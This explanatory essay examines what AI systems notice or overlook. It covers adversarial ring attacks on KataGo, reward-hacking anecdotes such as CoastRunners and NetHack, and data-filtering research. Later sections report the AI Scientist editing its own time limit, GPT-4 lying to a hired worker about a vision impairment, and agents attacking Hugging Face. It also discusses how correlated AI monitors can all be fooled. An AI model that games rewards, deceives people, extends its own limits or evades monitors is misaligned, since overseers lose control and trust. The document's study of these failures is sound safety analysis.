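The Go expert on the research team thought that the saving move would be trivial for anyone who normally played at KataGo's level, and that someone who had been playing for a few months might find it too. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

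David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can return to where it started without the network detecting this, so the network counts the same liberties again. If a ring has three liberties and the network in effect counts them four times, the group will look as safe as one with twelve.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but the ring shape clearly matters. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the new position very differently. The network misjudged rings even though ordinary code counts the liberties and gives it the results.

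### Who wins and who loses

The attacker's results against KataGo were as follows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

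The attacker plays poorly against anyone else. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. After a month of public games on a Go server, it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So beginners can beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats world champions. If the attacker were simply better at Go than KataGo, it wouldn't lose to beginners, so it must be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo.

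People can exploit the flaw too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the program's games and then used it without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, which was the strongest bot available on the server. He also won after letting the bot start with nine extra stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several of the best Go programs in the same way.

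An earlier attacker exploited a different flaw by tricking KataGo's network into passing, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. After its last move in these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent, but it won only 1.2 per cent of them. The trick worked almost every time against the network alone, but it stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits a move. The ring attack still usually works at about 10 million visits. This is probably because a search only has to look a couple of moves ahead to find that passing loses, whereas the capture of a ring is much further away.

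### The saving move is already on the list

The move that saves the ring is legal, and the search can examine it. Wang and colleagues tested how much searching KataGo would need to choose it. They took ten games that KataGo had lost to an older version of the attacker and went back to the last position in each from which KataGo could have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

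The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the fully trained attacker with a million visits per move, and gave KataGo a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. The stronger attacker had learned to set its traps earlier. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance in its games against high-search opponents, compared with 6.4 against opponents that searched less.

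Two extra moves can make a large difference because of how the search distributes its visits. Suppose the capture is eight moves away and four of those moves are the attacker's. The network rates the ring as safe and the attacker's moves as pointless, so each of them gets only 2 per cent of the visits available at that point. Even if KataGo's own replies are the expected ones, the share of visits that reach the capture is 0.02⁴, or fewer than two in ten million. Almost all the others show KataGo winning easily whatever it does, so the move that saves the ring is rated no better than one that gains a few points elsewhere.

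In a real search, an alarming result makes the program examine the line that produced it more often, which is why a longer search often helps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an infinite search would never make a mistake, but any search that stops before the end of the game relies on estimates at the points where it stops. If those estimates all share an error, the program can examine the right move many times and still reject it.

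KataGo's mistake therefore resembles that of System A, which considered the coach but rated it too low because of an old timetable. KataGo generates the options but can't compare them properly because it misses that the ring is in danger. The cause may be a missing concept. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognize.

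### Three attempts to repair the flaw

The simplest repair is to train the program on more positions with rings. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and in December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of these games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. He later increased the share to a few tenths of a per cent. Within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

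Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had trained on rings for longer. Against the December 2023 version, they found a new attack that didn't use rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't take a stone back, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but became much less effective when KataGo searched more. Wu added examples of this attack and of newer ring attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that used a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

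The researchers also spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a modest search, KataGo usually learned to beat every attacker it had faced. But the final attacker, which had used about a quarter as much computing power as the final KataGo, won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker from outside the nine rounds won 81 per cent at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Nearly all these attacks used rings that differed in size, location or the stones inside. A person would find these variations minor and equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over reliably to the next.

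The third repair was to replace the network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board largely in small neighbourhoods, which fits the idea that it loses track of where a ring begins. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits. A retrained attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had not been trained against a program of this kind, still won 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits.

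The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgements, so neither side learns to exploit a badly defended ring.

"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" gives some grounds for hope. Defending against a known, fixed attack takes little computing power, and the defences made new attacks take more computing power to find. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A faster way of producing many different attacks might therefore succeed where nine rounds failed, and so might training against a varied population of opponents. The newest network attacked was KataGo's from May 2024, so the results don't cover later versions.

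### Positions that people settle with an argument

Chess programs have a similar weakness. In 2017, an institute founded by the mathematician Roger Penrose published a position in which White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Chess programs of the time rated it an easy win for Black, but a person can see that the game should be a draw. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so they can never attack a king that stays on light ones. White can leave the wall alone and keep the king on light squares until each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, at which point the rules allow a draw.

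The person doesn't need to look fifty moves ahead, because the argument about light and dark squares covers every continuation. A program that examines one line after another finds that Black still has far more pieces wherever it stops, so its estimate is wrong. It may still choose the right move, since a program playing White might move its king back and forth for lack of anything better to do. The error would matter more earlier in the game, when the program could reach such a position by giving up pieces but would reject the idea because it evaluates the position as lost.

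Wang and colleagues built a Go position that people can solve with a similar argument. Black has several unconnected groups, with two empty points between each neighbouring pair. If White plays on one of those points, Black plays on the other and connects the pair. If White plays anywhere else, Black can connect any pair. Black can therefore connect all its groups and capture a large white group. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the need to reply correctly every time over a long sequence of moves. A program that found each correct reply 95 per cent of the time and needed ten in a row would fail about 40 per cent of the time.

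Different programs may find different solutions. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of chess players based on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and rewarded them for playing in different ways. The team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero did alone, including positions like Penrose's. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening improved the team's rating by 50 points, equivalent to scoring about 57 per cent against AlphaZero.

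But combining different programs helps only where they make different errors. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, though it had trained against neither. People who adapted the attack to these programs did much better. A team of KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo could still agree that a doomed ring of stones was safe.

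### How much of this applies to a general system

KataGo can only play Go, and nobody can explain its flaw to it in words. A novice can learn to watch for rings from a sentence or two of advice, but KataGo needed many practice games and still fell for rings of a slightly different shape afterwards. It also doesn't learn between games, so Pelrine could beat the same bot 14 times with the same trick. A general system that could read about the attack, remember its defeats or write a short program to check a group's liberties would presumably soon stop losing this way. This seems a good reason to expect a general system to do much better on flaws that someone has already discovered.

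However, somebody has to discover the flaw first. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it and used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before they did. For about three years, there was no warning for a general system to read.

Self-play is a less certain difference between Go programs and a broader system. A system that learns from human writing will read about many situations it would never have created itself, including other systems' mistakes. But if its developers then reward it for success on simulated tasks, it could still learn habits that work in those tasks and fail in situations the tasks rarely produce. Rings are rare in ordinary Go, and any training will leave some situations rare. The Go results don't show how often a broader system would misjudge such situations, or how badly.

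KataGo also loses this way almost only to opponents who know about the flaw. Against everyone else it remains far stronger than any human, so the flaw rarely matters. Wang and colleagues' attacker also had unlimited access to a frozen copy of KataGo's network. A system that its owners kept private or that kept learning would be harder to attack. But Pelrine beat a bot without access to its network, using an attack he had learned from games against a public program. An attacker might likewise study one general system to learn how to beat another.

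Breadth helps most when something prompts the system to use it. A general system might be able to work out that a ring was in danger, just as Ana can work out that a coach would get her to the wedding. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave no such prompt, since it stayed above 99 per cent while the ring was being surrounded. A cautious system could routinely check even its most confident judgements, for instance by having copies of itself try to disprove them. The nine-round arms race was a simple version of this, and it made KataGo much harder to beat but didn't remove the flaw.

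## What machines have found that their designers missed

AlphaGo misjudged Lee Sedol's wedge in the fourth game of their match, but in the second game it had played a move that astonished the experts. Stories like this support the view that a superior mind would overlook very little, and researchers have published two collections of them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, covers artificial evolution, in which a computer makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps those that score best. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, adds 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them previously undocumented.

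### A stone on the fifth line

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver explains that Go players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, and his colleagues at DeepMind spent the next hour or two discussing what its plan could be. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says Go players now consider the move reasonable.

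AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, which alone would have made it favour the usual moves. DeepMind then improved it by having it play against itself. Silver describes self-play as a long accumulation of tiny discoveries, in which the program tries a variation, keeps it if it works, builds on it, and repeats this millions of times.

Everyone watching could see that the fifth line was empty and that a stone there was legal, but people dismissed the move because of a rule of thumb. Something similar happened in poker in 2017, when a program called Libratus beat top professionals. With $100 in the pot, a professional would usually bet between $25 and $100, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had misjudged such bets. Noam Brown, who led the program's development, says they had long ignored these bets because they associated them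 with bad players.

### Did AlphaGo Zero find what people had found?

A program can find moves people miss without finding the moves people see. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, learned Go without any human games. According to Silver, over 40 days of training it discovered all the joseki that people play, which are standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. He says it then dropped some of them in favour of its own. If he is right, this is unusually direct evidence for the coverage claim, at least in one part of one game.

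Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* when each of five human joseki (standard corner sequences) first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. These times come from a training run of about three days and 4.9 million games, not from the 40-day run. The paper doesn't list any human joseki that failed to appear. Go players have catalogued thousands of joseki and variations, so we can't infer from these five what share of them the program found.

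Still, the five joseki are unlikely to be accidents. There are about 3 × 10^20 possible sequences of eight moves from an empty board, so a random player would practically never produce a particular one. The program must have learned to favour most of the moves in a joseki of that length by the time it appeared.

The paper also supports the second half of Silver's statement. After 47 hours, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was one common among professionals, but the program later switched to a new variation. Someone who watched only the finished program might wrongly conclude that it had overlooked the professionals' sequence.

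Silver and colleagues also measured how often the network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional had played. The two matched 49 per cent of the time after the three-day run and 51 per cent after the 40-day run. Even a network trained to imitate human players reached only 54 per cent, so much of the disagreement probably arises because a position often has several reasonable moves. These figures don't measure how often the network overlooked the professional's move, which could have been its second choice.

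Ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, are among the first things Go beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after years of training. Self-play gives a program far more practice at openings than at rings, because every game has an opening and few have a ring.

DeepMind (2018) reports a similar rediscovery in chess. Its program AlphaZero arrived at common human openings and familiar ideas about protecting the king and arranging pawns, then added ideas of its own. This makes it more plausible that strong learners find much of what people know about the situations they meet most often, but it doesn't show how much they find in rarer ones.

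### Loopholes in the score

Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean doing well in the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

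The agent learned this through reinforcement learning, which starts with more or less random actions and makes those that lead to reward more likely. Once the boat happened to circle in the lagoon and collect points, training made it circle more often. A person who cared only about points might well have found the lagoon too. The researchers missed it because they thought of the game as a race and had no reason to look for ways to score without racing.

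More capable systems can find loopholes that earlier ones missed. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than they had expected, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations, and the other monsters then appeared to change shape at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the software counted this as a success. Earlier agents could have used the same trick in this environment but never found it. The researchers had used a language model to judge what looked like progress in the game, and they suspect that this led their agent to explore more deeply.

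Another of Dharna and colleagues' anecdotes is evidence against the performance claim, although they present it as an example of a clever loophole. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and building things, and then rewarded it for obtaining items. If a player selects an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item seems to be in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The agent learned to collect rewards this way. But it couldn't use a crafting table it got like this, so it couldn't make the wooden pickaxe and the better tools that follow, which would have earned it far more.

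By its own measure of success, the agent did worse than it would have with the ordinary plan that the people in the videos followed. The trick had kept it from using a better plan, as the familiar checkmate did with the chess players. A second agent, trained only on videos of the first few minutes of play, made real tables. The researchers think its training had given it a stronger habit of carrying out these basic steps properly.

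### Surfing on boxes

In another OpenAI experiment, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable walls, ramps and boxes. At first, the world had no edges. The hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it.

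For a while, the agents did what the researchers had hoped. The hiders blocked the entrances to rooms with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Later, the seekers learned to jump onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had assumed that agents would move much as people do, but the simulation let an agent push itself along even when its feet were off the ground. The hiders discovered that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at a precise angle, it would pass through the wall and disappear, so the seekers could no longer use it.

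People rarely try to move a box while standing on it, because they know this doesn't work in the real world. The agents lacked this knowledge and found the option by playing a very large number of games.

Artificial evolution can get around a constraint without any planning. In an experiment from the earlier collection, researchers studying self-copying computer programs tried to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. They tested each mutant separately and discarded the fast ones, but copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The surviving programs did not copy themselves when given the test's inputs, so they passed, but they copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

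Such surprises also happen outside simulations. OpenAI reported that agents it was testing in July 2026 had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that it learned only afterwards that they were involved.

### An experiment its designer thought impossible

In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program combined simulated lasers, crystals and other laboratory equipment at random and calculated the result. When an arrangement did something useful, the program added it to its stock of parts for use in later designs.

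Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states. He assumed it could combine these into at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later, it had found an arrangement with 10. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair, but in the program's design, one crystal produced all four photons, and quantum mechanics left it undecided which crystal that was. This uncertainty added another way for the photons to be entangled.

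After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realized that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous early-1990s experiment by Leonard Mandel's group. Krenn hadn't known about it. A physicist who remembered that experiment might have seen that nine wasn't the limit. But nobody had applied the technique to this kind of entanglement in more than twenty years, so the rest of the field had missed this use of it too.

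Sometimes the experts have thought of the option and have a good reason to reject it. Researchers trained a program to control the magnetic coils that contain the hot gas inside an experimental fusion reactor. The program kept the gas stable by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The engineers were surprised that it worked, but asked the researchers never to do it again, because the strain could break the machine. The program hadn't failed by its own measure, but it had left out the consideration that mattered most to the engineers, because nobody had included mechanical strain in the reward.

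### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides stronger evidence of machines finding what people have not, because mathematicians track which problems remain unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

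OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget. The table combines all its attempts on the problems it solved at least once and on 56 others it tried repeatedly.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
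| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 |

Problem 1 is an example of what people had missed. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number can be. He conjectured that for *n* numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. After mathematicians had worked on the question for 95 years, Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, however small a fraction we choose, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^*n*.

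People sometimes miss a solution because they haven't put concepts they already have together in the right way. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's argument for problem 74 as elementary, although the mathematicians who posed the problem had suspected the opposite answer. They also warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone happened to miss. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to that problem.

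These results don't measure whether a system notices everything a person would. All 68 were problems that people had failed to solve, so a system could solve every one and still overlook something a mathematician would notice elsewhere, just as System B found the lift but missed the coach.

Astra also missed solutions that existed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Astra had failed on a dozen of those 17 in Adamczewski and Bloom's tests. Some of these failures may not be oversights, because a model can find the right argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

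### Successes without failures

Unlike collections of anecdotes, the Erdős test counts failures. Suppose researchers train 10,000 agents, each in an environment with one loophole. If the agents find 90 per cent of the loopholes, there will be 9,000 surprises to write about. If they find only 1 per cent, there will still be 100, enough for a collection of 26. The collections show that such surprises happen in many fields, but they are compatible with almost any rate of oversights.

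Announcements of mathematical results have the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed in a 2026 lecture that people announce successes but not failures. Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, has acknowledged that the company also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many.

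A designer's surprise also shows only that one person or team, usually busy with a different question, didn't foresee something. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who asked what would happen if a simulated humanoid robot could keep moving after it fell over. The researchers assumed that it couldn't travel without its feet touching the ground, but it slid along on its hips. The earlier collection already included a six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved without using its feet. Anyone who remembered that example might have predicted the new one.

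### Finding by trial and finding by foresight

Most of these systems tried things until something worked. If an agent has a one in a million chance of stumbling on a trick in any one game, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 4.9 million games, the number AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Training can then make the trick more common. An agent that gets only one game will almost certainly miss the trick, and the long-run guarantees for limited reasoners don't help it.

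If a plan has to work the first time, the system must recognize that it will work before trying it. Practice can provide this foresight. AlphaGo played move 37 only once in front of Lee, but it had learned from a vast number of earlier games and could search ahead before choosing. Practice is easy in Go because the rules are simple and a computer can simulate them perfectly. For most plans in the real world, a system would have to practise in an imperfect simulation. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in a way that made the fireballs go out, a strategy that relied on faults in the imitation and would fail in the real game.

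Language models can sometimes find a plan they haven't practised. The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, ran into a two-hour limit on its experiments and edited the code to extend the limit instead of making its program faster. In a test of GPT-4, researchers suggested that the model hire a worker to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker believed it. Most people would think of these options, so the examples are modest evidence that a model can notice what a human would in situations it wasn't specifically trained for.

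The mathematical results are somewhere in between. Astra had never solved these problems before and couldn't have found the answers in its training data. But it worked for at least 15 hours on each of its two solutions in the fixed-budget run, with tools that let it test its ideas, and a failed attempt cost only money. A system planning something irreversible would have no equivalent of Lean to check that its plan was sound.

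## Safety arguments that depend on what an AI will notice

AI systems have found tricks their designers never imagined, and they have also missed moves an amateur would have seen. A safety argument usually depends on them doing only one of these. Suppose Ana gives an AI assistant her bank card and asks it to get her to a wedding. She might think this is safe for any of four reasons.

A user might assume that her AI assistant won't think of emptying her savings account to hire a helicopter. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticize this kind of reasoning, complaining that people keep proposing to outsmart a superintelligence with tricks that even a human adversary would anticipate. They think Hollywood has the same misconception, since a film could easily show a ten-year-old beating Magnus Carlsen with illogical moves that no professional would have considered.

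Ana might instead assume that the assistant won't steal a car because the coach would serve its purposes better. Arbital makes this argument about the paperclip maximizer, assuming that the agent is instrumentally efficient. But even an efficient assistant might choose a third plan that Ana would hate, so to conclude that she is safe, she has to assume that she hasn't overlooked anything herself.

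Or she might count on the assistant to notice what she misses, such as the marathon that has closed the road, or a cheap coach when she is about to hire a car she can't afford. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues discuss a large-scale version of this, which they call deference. AI systems may eventually become too complex for people to judge, and developers would then have to ask trusted AI advisers whether other systems are safe.

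Finally, she might believe the assistant can't forge a ticket because its developers removed everything about forging tickets from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons.

### How the odds depend on the argument

Suppose there are five ways to misuse the card, and the assistant notices each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If it would act on any it noticed, Ana is safe only if it misses all five, which has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent.

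Suppose the journey involves 100 hazards, and the assistant notices each independently with probability 0.99. If Ana needs it to notice every one, her chance of being safe is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. On average, the assistant would miss one hazard per journey.

A safety argument is much stronger if it needs only one success among several attempts. Suppose three monitoring programs watch the assistant, and each detects a theft with probability 0.99. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a theft only one time in a million.

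In practice, though, these failures are rarely independent. An assistant that fails to think of one trick with a bank card will probably fail to think of similar ones. Suppose it notices each misuse with probability 0.1 on half of its journeys and 0.9 on the other half. The average is still 0.5, but it now misses all five misuses on about 30 per cent of journeys.

The table shows how much correlation changes each result. For the hazards and the monitors, the middle column assumes a detection probability of 0.999 on nine journeys out of ten and 0.909 on the tenth, which again leaves the average unchanged. The last column assumes that the assistant or the monitors notice either everything or nothing.

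| What Ana's safety requires | Independent | Partly correlated | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses all five misuses | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| The assistant notices all 100 hazards | 37% | 81% | 99% |
| At least one of three monitors notices a theft | 99.9999% | 99.992% | 99% |

Correlation makes the assistant more likely to miss every misuse, and also more likely to notice every hazard. But it makes the monitors less useful. If all three have the same blind spot, Ana gains nothing from the extra two, and thefts get through 10,000 times as often as they would with independent monitors. Clymer and colleagues contrast AI monitors with car brakes. A designer can fit each wheel with its own brake so that a single broken cable isn't a disaster, but AI monitors can fail together, for example if the system they are watching finds one strategy that fools them all.

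Correlation also changes how bad the failures are. The all-or-nothing assistant still misses one hazard per journey on average, but it catches every hazard on 99 journeys out of 100 and misses all 100 hazards on the other.

A safety argument that depends on a system never noticing an option also gets weaker the longer the system is in use. If a system thinks of a dangerous action in one session out of a thousand, testers who watch 100 sessions have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Over 10,000 sessions, the system will almost certainly think of it at least once. Additional sessions raise the risk much less if the system has no concept of the action, which is one advantage of keeping ideas out of the training data.

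### Planning for a miss without predicting one

A designer can think an AI will probably overlook an option and still guard against its use. Ana may be 90 per cent sure that the assistant won't think of her savings account. But if locking the account costs £1 and she would lose £1,000 if the assistant did think of it, leaving it unlocked carries an expected loss of £100, so she should lock it.

Clymer and colleagues describe "control arguments", which hold that restrictions such as monitoring will prevent a catastrophe whatever the system tries. These arguments assume that untrusted systems will pursue their best available strategy. This is a cautious assumption for designing the restrictions, and someone can adopt it even if they expect most systems not to behave that way.

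By the same reasoning, Ana should check for road closures herself in case the assistant misses the marathon, while still locking the savings account in case the assistant notices it. Both precautions are sensible, even though it would be odd to predict that the assistant will notice the account and miss the marathon. Evidence that AI systems overlook things, such as KataGo's trouble with rings, is therefore no reason to leave the account unlocked.

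Precautions take resources, and nobody can guard against every conceivable action, so estimates of what a system is likely to notice are still useful for deciding what to guard against first.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from the text it is trained on, so developers can try to keep an idea out by removing the documents that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with fairly harmless biological knowledge that stands in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter discarded every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage. They then trained new models on the rest and compared them with a model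 trained on everything.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Testing for the missing knowledge was harder, because anyone can score 46 per cent on the standard four-choice questions by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer correctly from the choices alone. In another version of the test, they had the models rate each answer separately, without the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

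The filtered models seem to lack the knowledge, rather than having a lapse that a hint would fix. Further training on the removed subject can serve as the hint, and the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of it. That is more than ten times what models have withstood when they learned such material first and developers suppressed it afterwards, although O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't a large amount in absolute terms.

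O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would protect the models better than ignorance. It didn't help, and the filtered models often scored higher afterwards. The researchers suspect that even the false documents made the models familiar enough with the field's concepts to guess better.

They then tested the models with the information available, using 1,000 questions that experts should be able to answer from memory but that other people could answer only with a summary of the relevant scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand and use them.

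Filtering therefore supports the claim that a model won't supply certain facts from memory, but it gives much less reason to think the model will lack them once it can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search would turn up the information, a malicious person could search for it without the model, so the model adds little. That is reassuring about human misuse, but less so if the worry is that the system will use what it finds in its own plans.

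The experiments also tested only whether the models could answer questions, not whether they would think of a plan. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and weaker than other models of their size.

### Would a more capable system reach the same ideas?

A system might work out knowledge that its developers removed. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that can't develop biological weapons at first but infers the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Machines have already worked out things they weren't taught. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences in Go without seeing a human game, and GPT-6 Astra disproved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

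But the answers in Go and mathematics follow from the rules, while most facts about the world don't follow from anything else a system knows. Ana's assistant can't deduce when the coach leaves, however clever it is, so it has to find a timetable or ask someone. Much of biology is similar, because people learned it from experiments whose results they couldn't have predicted. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering worked in their case because the knowledge was precise and came from a small share of the documents.

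General strategies are much harder to keep out of training data. An AI that had read nothing about AI could still learn from novels, history and office gossip that people lie to their supervisors and behave better when someone is watching. Deception appears in far more than 500 documents, but even if it appeared in only 500 and a filter caught each with probability 0.99, five would remain on average, and the chance of catching them all would be less than 1 per cent.

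When a plan needs both strategies and facts, a fairly small improvement in a system could make a large difference. Suppose a plan depends on ten missing facts. A system that can reconstruct each independently with probability 0.8 will recover all ten about 11 per cent of the time. A later system that can reconstruct each with probability 0.98 will recover them all about 82 per cent of the time. A filter that protected well against the earlier system might do little against the later one. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future research.

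### Stories about misbehaving AI

Much writing about AI describes how it might turn against us, and language models train on this writing too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how models behave. They trained four models the same size as those in "Deep Ignorance". One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1 per cent of artificial documents added. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

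The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, offering two actions for each, one of them misaligned (contrary to what its developers intended). In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles and podcasts, but not those in the questions based on textbooks.

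| Training text | Questions from articles and podcasts | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories about AI do seem to influence what these models choose, and adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The results were less consistent after all four models had been trained further to act as helpful assistants. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra stories about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's early training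 included many examples of it.

Every question named both actions, so the experiment measured which one a model picks, not whether it would have thought of the bad one by itself. The added documents about well-behaved AIs also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. The model that chose misaligned actions least often had therefore been exposed to a lot of text about them. Its good behaviour can't have come from ignorance of the bad options, which suggests that developers may not need to keep such ideas from a model to make it behave well.

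### Arguing that a system isn't capable of harm

Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This is an inability argument, and it often forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Six industries in Britain use safety cases. Clymer and colleagues set out in 2024 how an inability argument for an AI system would go:

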